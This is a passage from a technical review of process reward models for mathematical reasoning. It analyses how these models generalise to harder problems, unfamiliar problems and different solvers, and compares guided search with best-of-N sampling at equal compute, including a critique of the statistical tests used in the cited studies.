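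A test that more closely matches the search would use the same solver as the search. The tester samples several next steps from the same prefix, estimates each step's success probability with rollouts, and counts how often the PRM ranks the better step first. With 32 rollouts per step, the difference between two success probabilities near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.125, so only pairs whose estimates differ by at least 0.25, or two standard errors, are worth counting.

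### Harder problems or unfamiliar ones?

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, tabulated the F1 scores of open PRMs on each part of the benchmark, from the easiest problems to the hardest:

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
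| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels and Skywork-PRM-7B have similar F1 scores on GSM8K but very different ones on Omni-MATH. F1 combines the share of errors a PRM locates with the share of correct solutions it accepts. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on PRM800K went from locating 53% of errors to locating 30%, but it still accepted 86% of correct solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B went from locating 62% of errors to 14%, and from accepting 83% of correct solutions to 42%. In a search, the first PRM would let many bad prefixes survive alongside the good ones. Skywork-PRM-7B would also give low scores to many good prefixes, so the search could lose all its viable ones.

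Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to unfamiliar problems, since PRM training sets draw mostly on GSM8K and MATH. But the harder problems differ in other ways too. Their solutions are longer, so a PRM has more chances to mark a correct step as wrong. Correct solutions average 8.7 steps in OlympiadBench and 5.1 in GSM8K. The Qwen team left out the four least accurate solvers on the olympiad-level sets, which probably removed some of the easiest errors to spot. The human labels are also less reliable for harder problems. The first three readers agreed on 67% of faulty GSM8K solutions but only 48% of faulty Omni-MATH ones.

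Solution length explains little of the drop in Skywork-PRM-7B's acceptance of correct solutions, from 82.9% on GSM8K to 32% on OlympiadBench. If it wrongly flagged each step independently at the same rate as on GSM8K, it would accept about 73% of correct solutions with 8.7 steps. A badly placed threshold explains even less, because choosing the best threshold separately for each set raised this PRM's F1 only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

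General language models that the Qwen team prompted to check solutions offer a rough yardstick for difficulty, since their developers did not build them as step checkers for one set of problems. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, so a PRM trained on it should do relatively well on MATH if familiarity matters. It does. The table gives its F1 minus that of two general models:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K compared with | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
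|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −11.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −8.0 | +0.8 | −3.9 | −7.9 |

The PRM scores about as well as much larger models on MATH but 8 to 11 points lower on GSM8K, which is easier but unfamiliar. The gap is smaller on OlympiadBench, and Zhu and colleagues found from text embeddings that its problems resemble MATH problems more closely than GSM8K problems do. The PRM drops 18 points from MATH to Omni-MATH, while the two general models drop about 10. If the general models' drop reflects only difficulty, a little under half of the PRM's drop comes from unfamiliarity and the rest from difficulty. This estimate is crude because the general models have presumably seen a good deal of MATH-like text, and a 7-billion-parameter checker may lose more accuracy on hard problems than a larger one. Skywork-PRM-7B drops 33 points over the same range, but these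 figures can't separate the effect of its lack of relevant training from that of its lack of ability.

A cleaner design would hold the test solutions fixed and vary the training. A developer would train two PRMs from the same base model with equal numbers of labels, one on MATH problems alone and one on a mixture that includes olympiad problems, and exclude the test problems from both training sets. Suppose the first PRM scores 63 on MATH solutions and 45 on olympiad solutions, and the second scores 55 on the same olympiad solutions. Since the problems, solvers and solution lengths are the same for both PRMs, unfamiliarity accounts for 10 points of the first PRM's 18-point drop. Difficulty and other factors account for the remaining 8.

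The opposite check is to test on problems that are new but not much harder. Lightman and colleagues did something like this in 2023, using questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics contests. These tests appeared after the models' pretraining data had been collected, so the models could not have memorised them. For each question, the solver wrote 100 solutions, and each selection method picked one answer.

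| Exam | Questions | PRM | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the rows add up to 234.) The PRM's advantage held on every exam, even in chemistry and physics, which its training labels did not cover. Lightman and colleagues concluded that it tolerates "a modest amount of distribution shift", and the results support little more than that. The PRM's margin over majority voting is only two questions in physics and three in calculus. On the AMC the margin is 20 points, but the outcome reward model also beat majority voting by most of that amount.

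This result doesn't contradict the drops on ProcessBench. The exam problems were new, but the solutions came from the same solver that had produced the PRM's training solutions. The PRM, built on GPT-4, was also far larger than the 7-billion-parameter models in the table. It ranked finished solutions, so the test did not measure whether its scores for the first two steps of a solution would have carried over to chemistry.

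### Newer benchmarks

The Qwen team's own models are still the strongest trained PRMs on ProcessBench. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has an F1 of 78.3, averaged over the four sets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, published in September 2026, still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall, although the paper's new method beat it on MATH by 4.2%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model that the Qwen team only prompted, had already reached 87.9, and its score dropped just 11 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. So the benchmark's hard problems can be checked, and its labels are good enough for a capable checker to score well.

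PRMBench, another 2025 benchmark, grades step judgments on nine aspects in three groups, including whether the PRM detects redundant steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares ways of labelling steps on both benchmarks and finds that its own labels beat rollout labels on familiar and unfamiliar ProcessBench sets, and by 22% on PRMBench. A weakness of PRMBench is that a language model planted the errors in correct solutions, and these may be easier or harder to detect than the errors a solver makes on its own.

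Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, sorted solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into four groups, according to whether the reasoning was valid and whether the answer was right. They scored the solutions with an outcome reward and two PRMs, one of which was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K. The scores tracked whether the answer was right much more closely than whether the reasoning was valid. Solutions that were sound except for a late slip scored about as low as those with bad reasoning and wrong answers, which is defensible because they do contain an error. It is more worrying that solutions with invalid reasoning and right answers scored about as high as fully correct ones. This agrees with the Qwen team's finding that some open PRMs behave much like outcome reward models.

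*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest of the newer tests. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another response that can't be checked against a short answer. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees, spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as correct only if it was properly justified. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions agree at a single point and then assumed they agree everywhere, and an open 36-billion-parameter checker passed the step.

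On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32.5, Skywork-PRM-7B 8.4, and GPT-5, when prompted to check, 69.7. Pandit and colleagues describe the Qwen PRMs as well below random guessing, but they assume a guesser that is right half the time on solutions with and without errors. A guesser choosing at random among about nine steps and "no error" would be right roughly one time in ten, so the Qwen PRMs do carry information about where the errors are.

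As in the car problem, the scores are better at showing whether a solution contains an error than where the error begins. The 72-billion-parameter PRM gave at least one low score in 78% of the faulty solutions, but its first low score was on the step where the error began in only 28%. It also gave at least one low score in 44% of the solutions without errors.

The benchmark changed the problems, the solvers and the standard of proof together, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall from 78 to 37 is due to the problems. A PRM whose training labels came from checking final answers has had little chance to learn what counts as sufficient justification. The result is a reason for caution when using these PRMs to search for numerical answers to hard problems, and it comes close to ruling them out for finding proofs.

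### Solvers with a different style

Solvers write differently even when they solve the same problem correctly. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the task is to find the largest of five numbers whose ten pairwise sums are 101 to 109 and 111. In their illustration, GPT-4o analyses and calculates, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sets up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one tries out values in a short chain and gets the wrong answer. One good opening step is to note that each number appears in four of the sums, so the five numbers total 1,056 ÷ 4 = 264. Another is to name the numbers in increasing order and write $a + b = 101$. A third is to guess that the two smallest are 50 and 51, which happens to be right (the largest is 57). A PRM trained mostly on equations may treat the guess as unfounded, and one trained on a small model's solutions may have learned that guesses usually lead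 to wrong answers.

Strong solvers also make mistakes that are harder to detect. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's solutions, all three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Familiarity made a difference on correct steps, where Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own and 85% of GPT-5's. These checkers are prompted language models rather than PRMs, but nothing suggests that a PRM trained on weak solvers' errors would be better at catching a strong solver's.

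*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on PRMs. It tested seven open PRMs with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 solvers of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 500 MATH problems and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the solver, search guided by the Math-Shepherd PRM and two RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting. With the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, the same solver improved markedly as the compute budget grew. On the AIME, coverage rose a lot with more samples, but the accuracy of the PRM-based methods rose only moderately.

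Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to solver shift. In their account, a PRM misjudges steps from a solver it wasn't trained on, so a search that uses the PRM to choose every step gets stuck on poor solutions. This is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it. None of the seven PRMs was trained on Llama-3.1 solutions, so all seven faced a solver shift, yet four did not fail. The PRMs also differ in base model, labelling method and size. A better experiment would be to train two PRMs by the same method, one on solutions from solver A and the other on solutions from solver B, and test each with both solvers. If each PRM worked better with the solver it was trained on, the difference would measure the effect of solver shift.

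General skill at finding errors did predict success. Across the PRMs, Liu and colleagues fitted search accuracy on MATH as $7.66 \log X + 44.31$, where $X$ is the PRM's published error-finding score. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the score goes with about 5 more points of accuracy. The fit rests on only seven PRMs from four developers, but it does support screening PRMs on a step-checking benchmark before running a search with them.

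Their clearest evidence of a learned stylistic preference concerns length. The two RLHFlow PRMs share a base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one was trained on solutions from a Mistral model, which averaged 46.6 tokens per step (a token is a word or part of a word), and the other on solutions from a DeepSeek model, which averaged 58.4. When the two PRMs guided the same solver with the same number of candidates, the one trained on longer steps led it to write nearly twice as many tokens, although its training steps were only 25% longer. The difference may have grown because the preference acts again at every selection. In a case they examined, the PRM trained on shorter steps gave high scores to short, wrong solutions, while the other guided the solver to a longer, correct one.

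So two searches with the same number of candidates may differ twofold in computation. ProcessBench probably also misses this sensitivity to how solutions are divided into steps, because the Qwen team had a language model redivide every solution into steps of similar size before anyone scored it. In a search, the steps are whatever the solver puts between blank lines. A user can check for the problem with little effort by merging or splitting the steps of some correct solutions, without changing the words, and scoring them again. The score at a given point in the text should hardly change.

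PRMs also differ in how well their scores pick the final answer. After searches with Skywork-PRM-7B on the MATH problems, returning the single highest-scoring solution gave 83.0% to 85.8%, depending on how the step scores were combined, while a majority vote gave 86.8%. Some wrong solutions evidently received Skywork's highest scores. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, every rule for choosing the answer gave between 87.4% and 87.8%, including 87.6% for the majority vote. Liu and colleagues attribute the steadier result to the Qwen team's use of a judge model to filter training labels. Even with this PRM, the scores added almost nothing to the choice of final answer, so any benefit must have come from guiding the search.

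The results also depended on solver size, with guided search beating best-of-N for small solvers and losing to it for large ones. Liu and colleagues say that a strong solver doesn't need help choosing each step. These PRMs may also fail to detect the kinds of mistakes that a strong solver still makes.

### Solvers that revise their own work

Solvers trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length are a bigger departure, because they write long chains in which they try an approach, re-examine it, go back and start again. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the chains of such a solver, solved 63.3% of the AIME problems with one solution each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the same size, solved 36.7% even with the help of a 72-billion-parameter PRM. Search raised the distilled model's score to 83.3%, but that figure comes from the best method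 for each setting and doesn't show how much the PRM contributed beyond extra samples.

ProcessBench includes almost no long chains of reasoning. Its solutions average five to nine steps, and even on the olympiad-level sets fewer than one in ten has 15 or more. A long chain split at blank lines can have hundreds of steps, many of them fragments such as "let me check that". If a PRM wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, a flawless six-step solution has an 89% chance of raising no false alarm, but a flawless 200-step chain has less than a 2% chance. The minimum step score is then useless for long chains, and the average is too insensitive, since one fatal step among 200 changes it by at most 0.005. Pandit and colleagues avoided the issue by asking the solvers for a proof in marked steps and discarding answers with only a few dense steps. A search over raw chains needs a rule for where each step ends,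 probably one that uses larger blocks, each completing an attempt or a check.

It also has to decide what an error that the solver later corrects should cost. Suppose a solver works on the car problem and catches itself. The success probabilities are invented:

| Step | Is this step correct? | Are all steps so far correct? | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of 30 and 60 is 45, so the answer is 45 km/h. | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
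| Wait, the car spends longer on the slow leg. | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| On a 60 km road it takes 2 hours out and 1 hour back. | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| That is 120 km in 3 hours, so 40 km/h. | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Any of the three columns is a reasonable training target. Zhu and colleagues define their labels as in the middle one, which counts a prefix as wrong from its first mistake onward. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score the finished chain at zero, even though its answer is right and its final argument is sound. Labels for single steps would mark the ending as correct, but a search that used them to prune after the first line would still discard a chain with an 80% chance of success. The last column is the best for steering search. It depends on how reliably this particular solver catches its mistakes, so solver shift matters more here than in short solutions. The same first line should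 score near zero if the solver never rechecks its work.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) presents a PRM built for such chains, which scores both individual steps and the whole chain. It reports improvements in selecting training data, supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, and best-of-N. None of these uses involves dropping unfinished chains based on their scores. Pandit and colleagues later included the 7-billion-parameter version in their benchmark, where it accepted 93% of correct steps but flagged only 13% of wrong ones. Its F1 for finding the first error was 28.7, slightly below the 32.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was not specially designed for long chains. The benchmark used finished proofs, which leave out the solvers' false starts and doubts, so the result is stronger evidence that the PRM judges hard mathematics poorly than that it handles revisions poorly.

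A direct test is to cut long chains just after a mistake and again just after its correction, run rollouts from both points with the solver the PRM will guide, and compare their success rates with the PRM's scores. If the solver recovers from most of its mistakes but the PRM scores them all near zero, the search will discard chains that could still reach the correct answer. If the PRM's score doesn't rise after a correction, the search will keep penalising a chain for an error that no longer affects the answer.

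## Comparing guided search with best-of-N at equal cost

A PRM that finds errors reliably may still not be worth using to guide a search. The same computation could instead generate a larger number of complete solutions, from which the PRM picks the best. Guided search has to beat this best-of-N method using equal computation, and in an influential early comparison it sometimes did.

### The early positive result

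In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested both methods on 500 MATH problems, with Google's PaLM 2-S\* as the solver. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but even best-of-N exposed its flaws, because the top-scoring solutions often scored well for reasons other than correctness. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset were too different from PaLM 2's. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own rollouts, so its scores estimated the success probability of the solver it would guide.

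The budget for each method ranged from 4 to 256 solutions' worth of text. At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N weighted. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse.

The comparison also depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the solver got them right in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse with a larger budget, while best-of-N did not. Beam search was consistently better on the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest. They argue that the PRM already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so searching harder for a high score only amplifies the misleading features it has learned to reward. On harder problems, where right answers are rare, guidance can make them more common.

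Picking the best method for each difficulty group roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count the compute used to sort the problems. Drawing 2,048 samples per problem to judge difficulty takes 32 times as much compute as the 64-solution baseline, so a user would need a method that takes much less.

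### Counting the cost

Snell and colleagues measured compute in units of complete solutions. A beam search that considers $N$ candidates at each stage generates about as much text as $N$ independent solutions, so they compared it with best-of-N at the same $N$. This measure counts all the text the solver generates, including text the search discards, but it leaves out the PRM's processing, which can take more compute than generating the text.

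Suppose solutions have ten steps of 100 tokens each, and the solver and the PRM both have 7 billion parameters, so processing a token takes about the same compute in either. A beam search that keeps four prefixes and generates six continuations of each produces 24 candidates at each of the ten steps.

| | Solver writes | PRM calls | PRM reads, with caching | PRM reads, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
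| Majority voting, 8 solutions | 8,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-8 | 8,000 tokens | 8 | 8,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Beam search, 4 × 6 | 24,000 tokens | 240 | 24,000 tokens | 132,000 tokens |

In best-of-8, the PRM processes each finished solution once and returns all ten step scores together. In beam search, it scores 24 candidates at each of the ten steps. If the software caches the PRM's internal results for earlier steps, each call processes only the 100 new tokens. Otherwise, the PRM reprocesses the whole solution so far at every call, for a total of $24 \times 100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 132{,}000$ tokens.

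With caching, the beam search processes 48,000 tokens. Best-of-N processes 2,000 per solution, so the search should be compared with best-of-24. Majority voting doesn't use a PRM, so it can generate 48 solutions with the same computation. Without caching, the search processes 156,000 tokens, equivalent to best-of-78 or a vote among 156 solutions. Comparing the search with best-of-8 would therefore give it three to ten times as much computation, depending on caching. If the PRM has 72 billion parameters, it uses about ten times as much computation per token as the solver, and even the cached search uses as much as a vote among 270 solutions.

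Beam search can take longer than best-of-N even when both use the same amount of computation. In best-of-N, the solver can write independent solutions in parallel, whereas beam search has to pause after every step while the PRM scores the candidates.

Some papers match methods by something other than compute. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) compares search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B with search guided by the probability a large general model assigns to each chunk of text, matching them by how many times per response the scorer ranks candidates. On GSM8K and MATH the two were within 0.3 points of each other, and on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science questions, the general model was 7.6 points better. Matching the number of rankings is a reasonable way to compare two guides, but it can't show whether either is better than best-of-N for the same compute.

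Both procedures should use the same PRM, because otherwise a difference between verifiers may look like a difference between procedures. The comparison should also include majority voting, which shows what extra samples achieve without a verifier. Coverage is worth computing for both the independent solutions and those the search finished. If the search has lower coverage, it may have discarded partial solutions that would have led to right answers. If its coverage is as good but its accuracy is lower, the PRM ranked the finished solutions poorly.

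### Best-of-8 against guided search on 23 benchmarks

Cinquin and colleagues published a much broader comparison in October 2025. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its companion PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 23 benchmarks (called "problems" in the paper), from grade-school arithmetic to the AIME. The table gives the average accuracy and the number of tokens the solver generated. It also converts those tokens into an equivalent number of independent solutions, using the 1.03 × 10⁷ tokens that each of best-of-8's solutions took across all the benchmarks. The p-values compare each method with best-of-8.

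| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written (× 10⁷) | Equivalent solutions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 8 solutions | 79.8% | 8.2 | 8 | – |
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | 8.2 | 8 | – |
| Majority voting | 71.4% | 8.2 | 8 | 0.010 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.043 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 18.7 | 18 | 0.039 |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 20.2 | 20 | 0.126 |
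| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% | 21.0 | 20 | 0.189 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 89.4 | 87 | 0.987 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 65.2 | 64 | below 0.001 |

No guided search had a higher average than best-of-8, and only greedy search with six candidates generated fewer tokens. Beam search generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS nearly eleven times as many. These counts exclude the PRM's computation, so they understate how much computation the searches used.

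The comparison favors the methods that use more compute, since the compute used for MCTS would be enough for best-of-87. Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-64 with the same solver and PRM on a few of the same benchmarks. It scored 75.8% on GaoKao 2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, compared with 75.6% for MCTS, and 51.4% on OlympiadBench, compared with 47.9%. MCTS did better on Minerva Math, scoring 42.1% to best-of-64's 33.8%. However, majority voting on Minerva also fell, from 41.2% with 8 solutions to 34.6% with 64, so the two runs probably differed in more than the number of solutions.

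Best-first search finished a solution in only 53% of cases, compared with more than 96% for the other methods in the table, so its result is weak evidence of how well it picks answers. It probably failed to finish so often because a short prefix has fewer steps that could be wrong and so tends to score higher than a long one. The search then keeps returning to short prefixes until its budget runs out.

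### Two equal averages with very different p-values

MCTS and greedy search with 20 candidates both average 71.2%, which is 1.5 points below best-of-8. Yet the p-value is 0.987 for one and 0.039 for the other. Cinquin and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works like this:

1. For each benchmark, subtract the accuracy of best-of-8 from that of the search, and drop any ties.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
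3. Add up the ranks of the benchmarks the search won, and separately those of the benchmarks it lost.
4. If the methods were equally good, the two sums should be similar. The p-value is the probability of sums at least as unequal as the observed ones.

Applying these steps to the published accuracies gives:

| Compared with best-of-8 | MCTS | Greedy search, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks won, tied, lost | 10, 2, 11 | 4, 2, 17 |
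| Largest loss | 42.3 points | 14.3 points |
| Rank sum of wins | 116 | 58 |
| Rank sum of losses | 115 | 173 |

Greedy search scored slightly lower than best-of-8 on most benchmarks. MCTS beat best-of-8 about as often as it lost, but on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice set of science and mathematics questions, it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. That single loss lowers MCTS's average, but the test counts it only as rank 21, the same as a 15-point loss. Without MMLU-STEM, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%.

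A score of 31.7% on questions with four options is not far above guessing, which suggests a technical fault more than a bad search. MCTS may also not have attempted every question in one 2024 exam set, because its score of 79.4% does not correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 91, while the scores of the other sixteen methods and baselines all do. The average and p-value reported for MCTS are therefore not solid evidence about the method.

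A high p-value also doesn't show that two methods are equal. Beam search with cumulative scores averages 0.8 points below best-of-8, with a standard error of about 0.95 based on the differences on the 23 benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to +1.1 points, so beam search could be a point better or nearly three points worse, although a large advantage looks unlikely at this setting.

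This calculation depends on pairing the methods by benchmark. The paper's table lists a standard error of about 5 points for each average, mostly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. Both methods were tested on the same benchmarks, so that variation cancels out of the difference between their averages.

The p-values just under 0.05 deserve some scepticism too. Cinquin and colleagues compared fifteen methods with the one that had the highest average, and the highest average among many methods is usually partly due to luck. A simple correction for fifteen comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. Greedy search and majority voting then no longer differ significantly from best-of-8, but best-first search still does.

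The test weights every benchmark equally, regardless of size. Two of the entrance exams seem to have only 14 questions each, so a difference of two right answers counts as 14.3 percentage points. It would also help to compare the methods on each question and count the questions that only one of them got right. If search solved 60 questions that best-of-N missed, and best-of-N solved 40 that search missed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

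### Looking harder for a high score

Cinquin and colleagues also tested whether greedy search failed because it sampled too few steps. They kept sampling until the best score reached a threshold $m^*$, known as the Gittins index, at which the expected improvement from another sample equals its cost $c$. This stopping rule comes from the Pandora's box problem in economics, in which a buyer pays to open boxes one at a time and may stop at any point and keep the best prize found.

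Suppose the scores of new steps are uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1. The expected improvement over a best score $m$ in that range is then $(1-m)^2$, so the threshold at cost $c$ is $m^* = 1 - \sqrt{c}$. At a cost of 0.05, the search stops when it finds a step scoring at least 0.78. At a cost of 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.90. To estimate the real distribution of scores $f$ at a prefix, the algorithm models $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$ as normally distributed and updates the mean and variance as it draws samples.

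With a constant cost of 0.05, this rule reached 70.5% using about 9 solutions' worth of text. With a cost that rises as the search uses up its budget, which encourages more sampling early on, it reached 71.4% using about 14 solutions' worth. Going from 6 to 20 candidates in plain greedy search didn't help either, even though the solver wrote more than three times as much.

The rule works well for deciding when to stop sampling if the goal is a high PRM score. But a higher score helps only if it comes with a better chance of success, and extra sampling also turns up more steps that the PRM scores too highly. If one candidate in fifty is a bad step with a near-perfect score, the chance of drawing at least one such step is 11% with 6 samples and 33% with 20.

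Cinquin and colleagues consider two explanations: the solver can't write good steps, or the PRM can't recognise them. They favour the second because coverage is 7.1 points above best-of-8 accuracy, so the solver wrote correct answers that the PRM failed to pick. This is good evidence that the PRM misjudges some finished solutions, but weaker evidence that it misjudges unfinished ones, which greedy search relies on it to score. About a third of the gap also comes from three multiple-choice benchmarks, where eight attempts can include the right option by luck.

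### How closely the scores tracked correctness

More direct evidence is that the PRM's score was less correlated with a correct final answer earlier in a solution. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the difference to poor credit assignment, meaning that the PRM has not learned which early steps lead to right answers.

Some drop is unavoidable, though, because early in a solution the outcome still depends on steps the solver hasn't written. Even a perfect estimate of success probability would correlate less with the result at that point. The correlations at different distances from the end also cover different sets of solutions. The average solution has 9.7 steps, so only longer-than-average ones have a score ten steps before the end, and those probably answer harder problems.

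The correlation may also overstate how useful the scores are to a search. Because it pools different problems, a PRM that gave low scores to every solution to a hard problem would produce a positive correlation even if it couldn't distinguish between candidate next steps in the same solution. Greedy search needs that ability, and computing the correlation among candidates that continue the same prefix would measure it.

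The PRM's scores correlated more strongly with correctness on the two benchmarks that resemble its training data. The correlation for the last score was 0.71 on MATH, 0.56 on GSM8K, and 0.47 on average across the other 21 benchmarks. The gap is present over roughly the last 30 steps, and before that the correlation is low on both kinds of benchmark. Resemblance to the training data doesn't explain all the variation, since correlations on the other 21 benchmarks range from 0.14 to 0.70, and AIME 2024, at 0.62, is above GSM8K. Correlations are also hard to compare between benchmarks where the solver's accuracy is 60% and those where it is 98%.

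### Other comparisons that favour finished solutions

Zhang and colleagues had already tried greedy search with a weaker solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on seven benchmarks. The solver generated eight candidates for each step in greedy search and eight complete solutions for best-of-N.

| Method | Verifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | None | 57.4% |
| Majority voting | None | 62.5% |
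| Greedy search | Skywork-PRM-7B | 62.2% |
| Greedy search | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.5% |
| Greedy search | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66.6% |
| Best-of-8 | Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model | 66.5% |
| Coverage of 8 solutions | None | 72.8% |

Greedy search with the 72-billion-parameter PRM is level with best-of-8 using the outcome reward model, but there is no result for best-of-8 using the same PRM. When the solver was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, that PRM ranked finished solutions slightly better than the outcome reward model did (69.3% against 68.9%), so best-of-8 with the PRM might have equalled greedy search here as well. The 7-billion-parameter PRM's one-point lead over majority voting comes entirely from MMLU-STEM, since the two methods have the same average on the other six benchmarks.

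Zhang and colleagues note that the solver generated about as many tokens in greedy search as in best-of-8. They add that the highest-scoring step may be wrong, and suggest a search that can backtrack.

Joo and Klabjan compared plain beam search with best-of-N, using the same small verifier, Skywork-o1-PRM-1.5B, and the same number of parallel solutions, 16 or 64. They tested two solvers on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, for a total of sixteen comparisons. Beam search won five, tied two and lost nine. With 64 solutions, it won on all four benchmarks with the weaker solver, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but on none with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Because the AIME has only 30 problems a year, many of the differences there amount to one problem or less.

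Ranking finished solutions had its largest advantage over PRM guidance with a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) uses one such model, Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. On GSM8K with a matched budget of eight, ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model scored 75.1%, PRM guidance 65.2% and majority voting 60.1%. With a budget of 32, ranking led PRM guidance by 12.7 points. However, the two methods used different verifiers, and a PRM may judge a diffusion model's half-filled text less accurately than ordinary prefixes.

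### Where guided search has won

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, report the opposite ranking. With a large budget of generated solutions, MCTS was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N was the most accurate until the limit was long enough for MCTS to overtake it.

Their test problems came from PRM800K and MATH-500, and their PRMs were trained on PRM800K and the Math-Shepherd data, so the test problems were about as close to the training data as they could be. The results are shown only as curves, with no solver named and no significance tests, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was or whether it would hold for another solver.

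The same study also found that PRMs trained on mathematics work on computer code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct writing eight programs per task, a mathematics PRM raised accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, from 81.5% with majority voting to 86.0%. A PRM trained on code reached 84.2%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, accuracy was 15.6% with majority voting, 22.6% with the mathematics PRM and 18.7% with the code PRM. The PRMs ranked finished programs in these tests, so the results don't show that a PRM could guide the writing of a program.

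Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that tree search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N while using fewer tokens. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B to solve each task and trained a value model on the solver's own solutions, so the value model's scores estimated the solver's future success. On GSM8K, a standard tree search reached 56.0% with 500 to 2,000 tokens, while best-of-32 reached 53.4% with 3,500. On Game24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the search reached 74.4% with at most 2,000 tokens, while best-of-32 reached 54.1% with 2,500.

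The comparison is uneven because the tree search uses "the environment reward" to score finished solutions, while best-of-32 relies on the value model. A program can check a Game24 answer without knowing the solution, so a fair baseline would sample 32 answers and return any that passes the check. Its accuracy would equal coverage, which could be far above 54.1%. If the reward on GSM8K came from the known answer, the search had information that no user has on a new problem.

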